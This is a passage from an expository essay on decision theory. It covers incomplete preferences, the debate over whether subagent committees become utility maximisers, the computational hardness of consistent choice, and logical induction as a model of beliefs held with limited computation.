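In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, because it describes people inaccurately and is hard to accept even as an ideal (quoted in Duarte 2026, *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*). He showed that an agent that satisfies versions of the other axioms still has a weaker kind of utility function. Whenever the agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has the higher expected utility. The reverse doesn't hold, because the function also ranks lotteries that the agent can't compare.

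In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can capture the preferences exactly. If an agent's preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity, there is a set U such that

L ≽ M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M for every u in U.

An agent has a gap between two lotteries when some utility functions in the set favour one and some favour the other. When all the functions rank lotteries the same way, the agent's preferences are complete and a single function is enough to represent them.

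Thornley gives an example in which you choose a career and care about love and money, but aren't sure how to trade them off. One utility function gives love a weight of 0.4 and money 0.6, and the other reverses the weights:

| Career | Love | Money | Utility if money counts more | Utility if love counts more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Accountant with a rise | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
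| Musician | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Both functions favour the rise, so you prefer it. They disagree about whether to be a musician, with or without the rise. They would agree on accountancy if the accountant's money score were above 15, and on music if it were below about 6.7.

Gaps can also come from uncertain beliefs. Truman Bewley, another economist, proposed that an agent with several priors should consider one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior. The earlier agent, whose probability for the left door ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, can't rank a bet that pays 1 on that door against a sure 0.4 or a sure 0.5, because the bet is better under some priors and worse under others.

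We could remove these gaps by requiring only one favourable prior. The agent then considers 0.4 at least as good as the bet, and the bet at least as good as 0.5. But it doesn't consider 0.4 as good as 0.5, so its preferences are complete but not transitive. Yudkowsky's repair has the same problem. If we treat gaps as indifference, the agent is indifferent between the egg and the album, and between the album and the egg plus a dollar, but it still prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

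Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study a wider class of agents, in which an agent is made up of several selves and each self has its own set of priors. They prove that completeness and a weak form of transitivity impose opposite requirements on how such an agent compares two options. One test is whether some self favours the first option under all its priors. The other is whether every self favours it under at least one prior. Within this class, completeness amounts to accepting a ranking if either test supports it. The weak form of transitivity, which forbids reversals between sure outcomes such as 0.4 and 0.5, amounts to requiring both tests to support it.

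Duarte drops completeness from a well-known simplification of Savage's theorem and lets the prizes be the results of quantum measurements. A set of pairs represents the agent's preferences, and each pair consists of a probability distribution over the states of the world and a quantum state for evaluating the prizes. Separating beliefs from values requires a stronger assumption than it does when preferences are complete. An agent with incomplete preferences can have the same overall ranking of prizes in every state of the world even if some of its utility functions give rankings that vary between states, so Duarte has to assume that each function's ranking stays the same.

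### Committees and contracts

Wentworth interpreted gaps differently in *Why Subagents?* (2019). For example, two people share a pizza and must both agree to any change. One wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. They will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and a one-topping pizza for one with both, but they won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms or the reverse. The pair has no utility function, but no series of trades it accepts will return it to the pizza it started with. Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over finitely many options. The smallest such committee has as many members as the *order dimension* of the preferences, a mathematical measure that is 2 in this example.

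Wentworth used committees to explain behaviour that depends on the past. Suppose you prefer New York to Boston if you have come from Washington, and Boston to New York if you have come from Philadelphia. We can split New York into two states according to where you came from. You can't move directly between them, so you never reveal a preference between them. He thought markets work this way, because the distribution of wealth among the traders is a hidden state that affects later trades.

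Wentworth later changed his mind when Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, argued that the members of a committee would sign contracts with one another until the committee had a utility function. Soares retells their conversation in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, and Wentworth and Lorell developed the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

In their example, John and David share a pizza and get three random offers to replace it. Either can veto a trade. John vetoes replacing mushroom with anchovy, and David vetoes replacing anchovy with pepperoni, so they sometimes end up with mushroom when both would prefer pepperoni. Before the offers arrive, each could agree to give up his veto with some probability. They would choose the probabilities so that the chance of ending with anchovy stays the same.

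To see the effect, suppose they start with cheese, which both like least, and each offer is equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. The right contract is for John to give up his veto for certain and David to give up his with probability 2/3:

| Final pizza | John's utility | David's utility | Chance without contract | Chance with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 4/64 | 1/64 |
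| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 9/64 | 9/64 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 14/64 | 17/64 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37/64 | 37/64 |

The contract turns three chances in 64 of mushroom into pepperoni and changes nothing else, so both of them gain.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar contract exists whenever an agent prefers B to A and can't rank C against either. If there are no such triples, the options fall into groups that the agent can rank from worst to best, and each option's utility is its group's position in that ranking. They conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences will tend to commit itself to complete ones, and that a policy no other policy dominates must maximise utility.

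They acknowledge some weaknesses. John and David look no further than the next trade when they vote, but plan far ahead when they sign the contract. The two must also agree on how likely each offer is. Commenters added that contracts can be expensive, and that people with private information can't always complete trades that would benefit both sides, which is a theorem of Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite.

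Thornley has a practical interest in this debate because he hopes to use preference gaps to build AI systems that neither resist shutdown nor try to cause it. He objected that the committee misses out on pepperoni only because its members don't look ahead. An agent that follows his policy and knows it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni will make at least the first trade. An agent without foresight doesn't know what it is missing, so it has no reason to change its preferences. On his account, the contract argument shows only that a far-sighted designer may want to complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, and a designer who wants gaps can leave them in.

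Even the designer may not gain. Suppose an agent will choose between A and B, which it can't rank, and choosing one of them would give it access to a better version of the other. If A and B are equally likely to be the one that does, the agent has an even chance of missing the improvement whichever it commits to.

### Offers the agent cannot foresee

Wentworth replied that looking ahead is not enough, because real agents rarely know which offers they will get. Thornley answered by treating an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose that if you give up accountancy for music, there is a 50% chance that someone will offer you the accountant's job with the rise, and a 20% chance that you would accept the offer. Becoming a musician then gives you a 10% chance of accountancy with the rise and a 90% chance of music. Its expected utility is 4.26 if money counts more and 5.84 if love does, compared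 with 6 and 4 for staying an accountant. You still can't rank the two options, so staying is not dominated.

A critic wanted a stricter standard. If the offer comes and you would take it, staying leaves you without the rise, and if you would end up a musician, you can't rank the results. On this view, staying is dominated because leaving is better in one case and worse in none. Thornley showed that this standard leads to circular preferences. Suppose a coin flip decides between two prizes. By the critic's standard:

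- the album is better than the album less a dollar on heads and the egg plus a dollar on tails;
- that gamble is better than the egg;
- the egg is better than the egg less a dollar on heads and the album plus a dollar on tails;
- and that gamble is better than the album.

A milder standard avoids this objection. Suppose a coin flip puts the egg in one closed box and the album in the other, and someone lays a dollar on the left box. Whichever way the coin landed, you can't rank the contents of the two boxes. But each box gives you an even chance of the egg or the album, and the left one also comes with a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that you should take the left box. Any agent with the kind of set of utility functions that Dubra and his co-authors describe would take it, since the dollar raises expected utility under every function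 in the set.

This changes how we should judge the agent with three starting points. If each starting point is equally likely, the agent has an equal chance of ending with the egg, the album or the egg plus a dollar. If it instead took the album from the first starting point and the egg plus a dollar from the second, it would have a one-third chance of the album and a two-thirds chance of the egg plus a dollar. It would have replaced its chance of the plain egg with an equal chance of something better, just as John and David do with their contract. The agent's own preferences therefore give it a reason to change its policy if it plans before it knows where it will start, but not if it already has the egg or the album in front of it when it starts planning.

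### Plans made in advance

In 2023 Sami Petersen formalized Thornley's side of the argument in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences neither force nor permit it to take a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. His agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and avoids any that another of these plans beat at an earlier point.

Petersen assumes a condition weaker than transitivity: no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but cannot rank A against C meets this condition. Petersen's rule, adapted from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), requires only this condition. It removes every option that the agent likes less than another, then any option that the agent considers equal to a removed one, and so on.

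Petersen proves that an agent that follows his rule and works backwards from its later choices is invulnerable in any finite decision tree, even if some outcomes depend on chance. Bradley's rule by itself does not guarantee this. The proofs hold for finite trees of any size, so this also addresses Wentworth's complaint that the trees in Thornley's examples are unrealistically small.

Critics replied that such an agent completes its preferences as it goes along. Each choice between options it can't rank limits what it may do later, so it might end up acting like a utility maximiser. Petersen calls this *trammelling*. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* answered that this "frontloads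 all the trammelling" into the first moment.

Wald's theorem shows how far the commenter is right, if we replace the hidden states with the agent's utility functions. Suppose there are finitely many plans and utility functions, the agent knows the probabilities, and it can choose among plans at random. Then any undominated plan maximises a weighted average of the utility functions, with a positive weight on each. This average is itself a utility function, and it agrees with all the agent's strict preferences.

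So an agent with gaps that plans everything in advance acts as if it maximised expected utility, and the first premise of the argument about AI holds for it. But its preferences don't determine the weights. In the career example, it might put most of the weight on love in one run and on money in the next. An observer could notice this by restarting the agent many times, but not from a single plan.

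The argument also requires that the agent has thought of every option. Petersen considers agents in worlds without chance that come across options they had not imagined. If later choices contain no new options, the agent's preferences don't become more complete in practice. If new options appear, earlier choices can settle some of the gaps in its preferences, but the number of options it can't compare with one another permanently limits how many gaps can be settled.

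## What limited computation does to consistent choice

An agent that plans everything in advance has to compare its possible plans, or policies, and there may be far too many of them. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and sees one of two signals after each move. A policy must specify an action for every series of signals the agent could have seen so far. For three moves, there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations and 2⁷ = 128 policies. For five moves there are about two billion policies, and for ten about 10³⁰⁸.

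The difficulty of finding the best policy depends on what the agent can see as well as on the number of policies. The number game has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, but a table with 1,000 entries is enough to find the best one, because the player sees the number and many routes lead to the same number. An agent that sees only signals needs an entry for each belief it might hold, and every history can lead to a different belief. With two signals and 50 moves, the table could need about 10¹⁵ entries.

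Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, for example as its square or cube. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed that there is probably no efficient method for solving POMDPs in general, even with a limited number of steps. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. They also showed that even after unlimited preparation, an agent probably couldn't carry out the best policy efficiently while acting.

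The problem is hard even if the agent receives no signals. In one example, a host sets a row of switches (music, heating and so on) for one guest picked at random from a list. Each guest has a wish about each of two switches and is happy if at least one wish is met. The host sets each switch once, without knowing who is coming. The final state is worth 1 if the guest is happy and 0 otherwise.

A state in this world records who the guest is, which switch comes next and whether a wish has already come true, so 100 switches and 300 possible guests give only about 60,000 states. But there are about 10³⁰ ways to set the switches, and the host needs the one that pleases the most guests. This problem is called MAX 2-SAT. No efficient algorithm can solve it if P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

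The host can easily find a fairly good setting by tossing a coin for each switch, which makes each guest happy with probability 3/4. But in 2001 Christopher Lusena, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk showed that for some other POMDPs, even good approximations are hard to find.

These results apply when the goal is given. They don't show that consistent choice itself is hard, because a host who turns on every switch acts consistently with a preference for switches being on.

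### The best program for a machine

If an agent can't find the best policy, we can ask for the best program its hardware can run. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed this standard, *bounded optimality*, in 1995. A program running on a particular machine produces a policy, including any delays and mistakes. The program is bounded-optimal if no other program for that machine has a higher expected utility in the agent's environment. A mail sorter, for example, should read postcodes as accurately as it can before the next letter arrives.

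The choices of the best program may still look inconsistent. Suppose the agent can keep its food or swap it round the circle from cookie to carrot to pizza and back to cookie, with values of 2 for a cookie, 1 for a carrot and 3 for a pizza, as before. It has one second to decide but needs two seconds to recognise the food. It starts with a carrot half the time, a cookie a quarter of the time and a pizza a quarter of the time. Always keeping gives an average value of 1.75 and always swapping gives 2.25, so the best program always swaps, which is one of the two policies that the toy theorem excludes.

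A faster machine could swap only the carrots, for an average of 2.75. This policy dominates always swapping, but the slower agent can't run it. Whether a policy is dominated therefore depends on which alternatives count as available. The slower agent still maximises expected utility among the programs it can run.

An observer who knows the machine's speed and how often each food comes up can still learn something. Let the cookie be worth a, the carrot b and the pizza c. Always swapping is at least as good as always keeping when

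¼(b − a) + ½(c − b) + ¼(a − c) ≥ 0,

which simplifies to c ≥ b. So the agent values a pizza at least as much as a carrot, but we learn nothing about the cookie. If the three foods came up equally often, we would learn nothing at all.

Finding the best program can be harder than solving the original problem, so Russell and Subramanian also studied a weaker standard. A program meets this standard if it would match the best one on hard enough problems when run on a machine faster by some constant factor.

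### Paying for computation

In *I Don't Want to Think About It Now* (2010), Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass instead model an agent that chooses among programs and whose utility depends on both the outcome and the computation used. They use this framework to explain several apparent biases, such as people's tendency to stick with what they already have.

Suppose the agent with the food now has enough time to recognise it, but doing so takes effort. Looking raises the agent's average from 2.25 to 2.75, so it should look if the effort subtracts less than 0.5 and otherwise swap without looking.

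If we can choose the penalty for running each program, we can make any policy optimal by penalizing every program except the agent's own heavily enough. Any policy is likewise optimal for some rewards on actions. Rubinstein raised a broader version of this problem when he wrote that, without the assumption of rationality, infinitely many plausible models can explain social phenomena, which leaves "a strong sense of arbitrariness".

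We can restore some content by requiring the same amount of computation to have the same disutility in every task. If the agent swaps without looking, the disutility of looking must be at least 0.5. If it uses the same amount of computation on another task to gain only 0.2, no single disutility explains both choices. We could also measure what the computation requires, for instance in electricity or delay, and ask whether that is large enough to explain what the agent gave up.

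### Deciding how to decide

Looking at the food takes effort, but so does working out whether to look. The agent would have to calculate the two averages and compare their difference with the effort of looking, and this calculation might take longer than looking. It could first estimate whether the calculation is worthwhile, but then it would have to decide how much effort to put into the estimate.

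In *How to Decide How to Decide How to…* (1991), the economist Barton Lipman modelled all the levels of this regress together and gave conditions under which they form one larger problem whose options include ways of deciding. We can then describe the agent as choosing optimally in that problem as the agent perceives it.

So the regress doesn't necessarily make optimal choice meaningless. But Lipman's construction doesn't give the agent a practical way to find the optimum, and an observer who can choose how to model the agent's perception of its options again has a lot of freedom in interpreting its choices. In real agents, evolution, training or a designer usually ends the regress by supplying a rule that the agent follows without deciding to. We can use bounded optimality to judge such a rule by its results.

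### When consistency is cheap

Limited computation can also favour consistency. Suppose an agent reads a menu one item at a time. An agent with a fixed ranking needs to remember only the best item so far, so 21 memory states are enough for a menu drawn from 20 possible items. An agent whose choice depends arbitrarily on the whole menu might have to remember every item that has appeared, which could take about a million states. *Decisions over Sequences* (2022) reports a similar 2003 result by Yuval Salant, who found that finite-state machines can carry out rational choice efficiently, while other ways of choosing need much more computation.

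This advantage depends on the agent being able to go through the options one by one. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) compares maximising expected utility to measuring every object in a collection and reporting the longest, which works only if there are few enough objects to measure. A shop may sell only 100 products, but a customer who can buy or leave each one has about 10³⁰ possible baskets.

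### Many decisions at once

In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Modibo Camara worked out which agents can still maximise expected utility when options multiply like this. In the model, an agent makes n decisions, and an outcome is a list of n results, x₁ to xₙ, each between 0 and 1, such as the incomes from n assets. The agent chooses among lotteries over these lists.

The agent must be able to choose between any two lotteries and from any *product menu*, which offers a separate set of options for each decision and lets the agent combine them freely. With n decisions and k options for each, the menu's description grows in proportion to n × k, but the menu contains kⁿ combinations.

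Camara calls the agent *rational* if its choices from all menus maximise the expected value of one continuous utility function u. The agent is *tractable* if an algorithm can compute those choices in a time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the menu's description. Suppose the agent is also symmetric, meaning that it doesn't care which result comes from which decision. Then, if P ≠ NP, a rational and tractable agent must have a utility function of the form

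u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ).

Such an agent can make each decision without considering the others, which economists call *narrow choice bracketing*. Conversely, making the decisions separately is enough to maximise this kind of function on product menus if f is easy to compute. The conjecture is fairly safe to assume by the standards of the field, since 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed it in a 2018 poll cited by Camara.

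This is a strong restriction. An investor who cares only about her total income must be risk-neutral, because no other attitude to risk gives a utility function of this form.

Part of the proof can be illustrated by turning the host's problem into a choice of lotteries. In one of Camara's examples, an agent collects fruit but can eat only one piece before the rest spoils, so u(x) is the largest of the results. Suppose each decision corresponds to a switch, and a guest is drawn at random. Choosing "on" yields a piece of fruit if the guest wanted that switch on, and choosing "off" yields one if the guest wanted it off. The agent gets something to eat exactly when at least one of the guest's wishes comes true. Its expected utility is therefore the share of guests pleased by the same settings, so an efficient way to maximise it would also solve MAX 2-SAT efficiently. Camara proves that similar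 constructions, from this problem or a closely related one, exist for every symmetric utility function that isn't a sum.

Without symmetry, an agent with limited computation can handle some links between decisions. Suppose where you live affects how much you value sunscreen and winter coats, but neither purchase directly affects the value of the other. You can work out the best purchases for each city and then choose a city. With ten cities and 100 such products that you can buy or leave, you evaluate about 2,000 options instead of about 10³¹ combinations.

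To state the general condition, draw a point for each decision. Join decisions i and j with a line unless we can write the utility function as

u(x) = uᵢ(xᵢ, the other results) + uⱼ(xⱼ, the other results),

where "the other results" leaves out both xᵢ and xⱼ. Now simplify the drawing by deleting points and merging neighbouring ones, trying to end up with as many points as possible that are all joined to one another. The largest number you can achieve is the drawing's *Hadwiger number*. Camara proves that for a rational and tractable agent, this number can grow no faster than the logarithm of n. The proof needs a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, but it also applies to algorithms that receive a limited amount of advice for each length of menu. Conversely, with such advice, an agent can efficiently maximise any easily computed utility function of this kind on product menus.

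In the cities example, the Hadwiger number stays the same however many products we add. But if every decision interacts with every other, the number equals n, which is far above the limit when n is large.

### When a better rule breaks the axioms

What should an agent do if its goal is not tractable? Suppose it wants to maximise the expected square root of its total income. It might settle for a rule that guarantees some fixed share of the best achievable result on every product menu. Under a conjecture intermediate in strength between the other two, Camara proves that for this goal and many others:

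- no rational and tractable rule guarantees any fixed share, however small, as the number of decisions grows;
- some tractable rule that is not rational guarantees at least half.

An example based on the proof has 98 decisions and 100 equally likely events. Each decision offers two options. The "spread" option pays 1 in a single event, different for each decision. The "bunched" option pays 1 in either of the last two events, whatever the decision. An agent that brackets narrowly and prefers more money always takes the bunched option, because a 2% chance of winning is better than 1%. This gives it a 2% chance of winning 98 in total, so the expected square root of its total winnings is about 0.20. The best combination, one bunched option and 97 spread ones, gives 0.99. With 9,998 decisions and 10,000 events, narrow bracketing achieves only about 2% of the best result.

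Camara's rule that guarantees half is greedy. It goes through the decisions in order and picks the best option given its earlier picks, as if all later decisions would add nothing. In the example, it first picks a bunched option, worth 0.02, over a spread one, worth 0.01. A second bunched option would add only 0.02 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.008, so it picks spread options from then on and finds the best combination.

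The greedy rule violates the continuity axiom, because even the smallest gain on an earlier decision takes priority over any gain on a later one. But relaxing continuity would not make all good rules rational. For the agent that can eat only one piece of fruit, for example, Camara describes a rule that chooses at random and guarantees about 63% of the best result.

The theorem implies that if one of these goals is easy to compute, any rational and tractable rule for it is dominated by another tractable rule whose choices no single utility function explains. On each product menu, this other rule works out what the rational rule and the greedy rule would choose, and takes whichever is better for the agent's true goal. It is never worse than the rational rule and is better on some menus.

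So if only tractable rules count as available, the first premise of the argument about AI fails for these goals. Every tractable agent that obeys the axioms follows a policy that is dominated by a rule that breaks the axioms. This doesn't contradict the result for finite games with ranked outcomes, because there every policy counted as available, however long it took to find. An exact maximiser of the agent's true goal would obey the axioms and do at least as well as any other rule, but it would be too slow.

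The hardest menus could be rare. In *Tractable Choice* (2023), Camara imagines an algorithm that solves 99% of problems in a minute and needs a year for the rest. Someone in a hurry could stop it after a minute and accept a worse choice in 1% of cases. Camara grants that this may be reasonable, but it isn't rational under the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. He concludes that the definition of rationality needs to change.

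The theorems also describe only how fast computing time must grow as decisions are added. They don't give a number of decisions at which the difficulty begins, so a capable machine may choose consistently on all the menus it meets in practice. But if the machine has to search through every combination, each additional yes-or-no decision doubles the number of combinations, so a machine 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more decisions in the same time.

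Camara assumes that the agent gets a plain description of every menu. A seller could make even a single yes-or-no choice hard by offering shares that pay only if a particular delivery problem has a route under a set length. The buyer would then be uncertain about a mathematical fact. Levine calls this logical uncertainty.

### What a finite record can show

Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Maximising utility within a budget is computationally hard in the worst case, but their working paper, *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2010), proves that this hardness makes no difference to purchase data. Any record of purchases that a utility-maximising consumer could have produced could also have come from a consumer whose utility function is easy to maximise. "Easy" means in strongly polynomial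 time, a strict standard under which the number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how large the numbers are. *Complexity and economics* (2011), a shorter account of the result, adds that the function is easy to maximise in every budget set, including those not in the record.

Acting like a maximiser can be much easier than solving a maximisation problem. Rubinstein gives the example of someone who always spends a fixed share of her income on one good and the rest on another. If the share is 30%, she acts as if she maximised x₁^0.3 × x₂^0.7, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts she buys, but she only has to multiply and divide.

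If a shopper's recorded choices contain no cycles, a utility function that is easy to maximise can fit all of them. We list the baskets she bought from best to worst, so that she never bought one when she could have afforded a different basket higher on the list. The utility of any basket is the rank, counting up from the worst, of the best listed basket it contains. Adding goods to a basket then never lowers its utility. To maximise this function, an imitator goes down the list and buys the first basket it can afford. This reproduces every recorded purchase and takes at most one check per listed basket.

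For example, bread costs $1 and cheese $2, and with $9 the shopper buys 5 loaves and 2 cheeses. Later, bread costs $2 and cheese $1, and with $6 she buys 1 loaf and 4 cheeses. She could have afforded the second basket on the first trip, but the first basket would have cost $12 on the second trip, so the first basket goes at the top of the list. If both goods later cost $1 and the imitator has $7, it buys the first basket. The real shopper might do something quite different, but you couldn't tell that from the record.

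Echenique and his co-authors explain a finite shopping record, whereas Camara's theorems restrict a complete rule for choosing from every possible menu. As Camara points out, an algorithm can memorise the best choice for any finite set of menus and do something easy everywhere else. He also lets the agent choose between every pair of lotteries. Those choices determine its utility function up to scale and zero point, so an observer cannot replace a hard utility function with an easy one. Many utility functions fit a shopping record, and the observer can pick one that is easy to maximise.

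The observer has the same freedom with a finite record of choices among Camara's lotteries. If some utility function fits the record, so does one that doesn't depend on any decision outside the record. The Hadwiger number then stops growing as n increases, so the agent could be both rational and tractable.

An assumption about choices outside the record can remove this freedom. Suppose an investor can choose either two assets that each pay $1 if a coin lands heads, or one that pays $1 on heads and another that pays $1 on tails. If her utility function is a sum with a term for each asset, she is indifferent, because every asset has an even chance of paying. If she strictly prefers the second pair, that choice alone is still compatible with tractable expected utility maximisation. But if we also know that she treats all assets alike, however many there are, and if P ≠ NP, then she can't be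 both rational and tractable. One strict preference is enough to show this only because the symmetry assumption covers countless menus that nobody has observed.

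## Beliefs that no bounded bettor can exploit

Limited computation affects an agent's beliefs as well as its choices. It leaves the agent unsure of things that follow from what it already knows, which is called logical uncertainty. Under the best-known argument that beliefs should obey the laws of probability, all such uncertainty is a mistake.

### The Dutch book theorem

Suppose an agent sets a price for a ticket on each claim in a finite list. A ticket pays $1 if its claim is true and nothing otherwise, and the agent will buy or sell tickets at these prices. A *Dutch book* is a set of these trades that loses the agent money whatever happens. A bettor can make a Dutch book against the agent exactly when the agent's prices break the laws of probability. This result is called the Dutch book theorem and goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti.

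For example, suppose only one horse can win a race, and the agent prices a ticket on the first horse at 30 cents, a ticket on the second at 40 cents, and a ticket on "one of these two wins" at 60 cents. A bettor sells the agent the first two tickets for 70 cents and buys the third for 60. The payouts cancel whichever horse wins, so the agent loses 10 cents.

For the other direction, suppose the prices obey the laws of probability. If we weight the possible cases by these probabilities, the bettor's average profit from any set of trades is zero, so the bettor can't make a profit in every case.

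The problem is that "whatever happens" covers only what is logically possible. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 1. Mathematics fixes the digit, so there is only one possible case. If the digit is 1, anyone who buys the ticket for less than $1 is certain to profit, and if it is 0, anyone who sells the ticket at any price above $0 is certain to profit. An agent that prices the ticket at 50 cents, or at anything other than its true value, is therefore open to a Dutch book, although the bettor has to know the digit to choose the right side.

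The same is true of every provable fact. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfectly coherent agent must be at least as sure of this as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

### Hacking's weaker standard

Savage, whose own theorem has this problem, pointed out in 1967 that someone betting on a distant digit of π would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a remedy in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, republished 2012). He counted a case as possible for a person unless she knows that it is not. A Dutch book then has to make her lose in every case she hasn't ruled out, and she must be certain of a theorem only once she knows it is one. Under this rule, pricing the ticket at 50 cents is acceptable.

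This standard permits too much. Suppose an agent knows that each decimal digit of π is one of ten possibilities. Its prices for the ten must add up to $1, but it may price 9 at 99 cents for every distant digit, even though it will be wrong about nine times in ten. The standard also permits an agent to never settle a question that it could settle with a minute's thought. We want to criticise an agent for missing patterns that are easy to find, but not for missing hard ones.

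### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues do this by limiting what the bettor can compute. Their agent prices a ticket on every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises its prices each day. A slow process publishes theorems as the days pass. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling tickets. A program computes the trader's orders for day n in time that grows at most polynomially with n. The orders can depend on all prices so far, including that day's.

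We value a trader's holdings under every way of marking sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far. The trader *exploits* the agent if, over all days and all these possibilities, its net losses are bounded but its net gains are not. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no such trader exploits it.

Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and then gains 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is provable, a trader that buys ten tickets on A at 20 cents and ten on B at 30 cents has paid $5 for holdings worth at least $10.

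This criterion is much weaker than ruling out Dutch books. It allows a logical inductor to take sure losses, as long as the total that any one trader can win from it stays bounded.

Orders must also vary continuously with prices, because of sentences like "this ticket costs less than 50 cents today". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the ticket is a bargain. Otherwise, the sentence is false and the ticket is worthless. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price. A trader whose orders change continuously from buying to selling must neither buy nor sell at some price, and the agent can choose that price.

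### How to compute the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute the prices of a logical inductor for any computable process that publishes theorems. Their construction has three parts.

The first is a market maker that protects the agent against a single known trader. It looks for prices at which the trader would not trade, except perhaps to buy at $1 or sell at $0, which can't make a profit. For example, if the trader would buy 1 − 2p tickets at price p, and sell when this number is negative, the right price is 50 cents. With many sentences, each price may affect the orders for all the others, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. The market maker approximates these prices closely enough to limit the trader's profit on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so the total over all days is less than $1.

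Next, a budgeter scales down a trader's orders so that the trader can never lose more than a set number of dollars. The budgeter leaves the orders unchanged if the trader would have stayed within budget anyway.

The last part is a trading firm that combines all the traders. A program can list every polynomial-time trader, and the firm gives the kth trader with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, so their combined losses are at most $2. If any trader could make unlimited profits, the firm would too, because losses of $2 couldn't cancel them. But the market maker sets prices that keep the firm's profit below $1, so no polynomial-time trader can exploit the agent.

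### What follows from the criterion

The price of each sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 50, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, gaining at least 10 cents each time without ever holding more than one ticket. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability. The limiting price of every theorem is $1, and if A implies B, then B's limiting price is at least as high as A's, even if neither is provable.

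Prices can also approach the right values before proofs are available. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and each run takes far longer than the one before. The claim that the nth run will output 0, 1 or 2 is easy to write down but very slow to check. Its price on day n still approaches $1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy a ticket for less than, say, 99 cents, wait for the run to finish and make at least a penny. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the agent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

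The prices match the frequencies when there is no pattern to find. If no trader can tell which of a series of very distant digits of π are more likely to be 7, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Levine suggests that an AI agent that can read another program's code could also use such prices to estimate how likely the program is to cooperate before anyone has found a proof either way.

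### What the criterion lacks

None of these theorems limits how long its result takes to appear. The price of the nth claim eventually stays above 99 cents, but that could take a billion days. A logical inductor remains one if you change its prices on any finite number of days, so no finite record of prices can show that an agent isn't a logical inductor, even if the prices are absurd for a billion years.

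The algorithm is also far too slow to be practical. The market maker checks possible price lists one at a time, testing each against every way of marking the relevant sentences true or false. With 100 sentences, each list requires about 10³⁰ checks. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs, and no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve.

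Some reliance on limits is unavoidable, because no program can compute coherent probabilities for all sentences of arithmetic to any accuracy we like. If one could, even a rough calculation would always separate provable sentences, which have probability 1, from disprovable ones, which have probability 0. A strengthened form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no program can do this. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, conclude that the best we can have is a program whose guesses approach the right probability over time. We cannot tell at any stage how close a guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They consider such probabilities as useless to us as ones that arithmetic cannot define at all.

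That is a fair description of any single price on any single day, but it understates the ability of logical inductors, which learn easy patterns long before those patterns are proved.

Finally, the theory has no account of preferences. Tickets pay in dollars, and traders are scored in dollars. The agent has beliefs about mathematics but no goals and no way to decide which questions are worth thinking about.

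### Bettors who can combine only a few claims

We can get guarantees at finite times by restricting the bettor much further. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) considers traders that can combine at most k logically linked claims. For any fixed k, a computer can check efficiently whether such a trader can make a sure profit. Checking that prices are fully coherent is NP-complete, so no efficient method exists if P ≠ NP.

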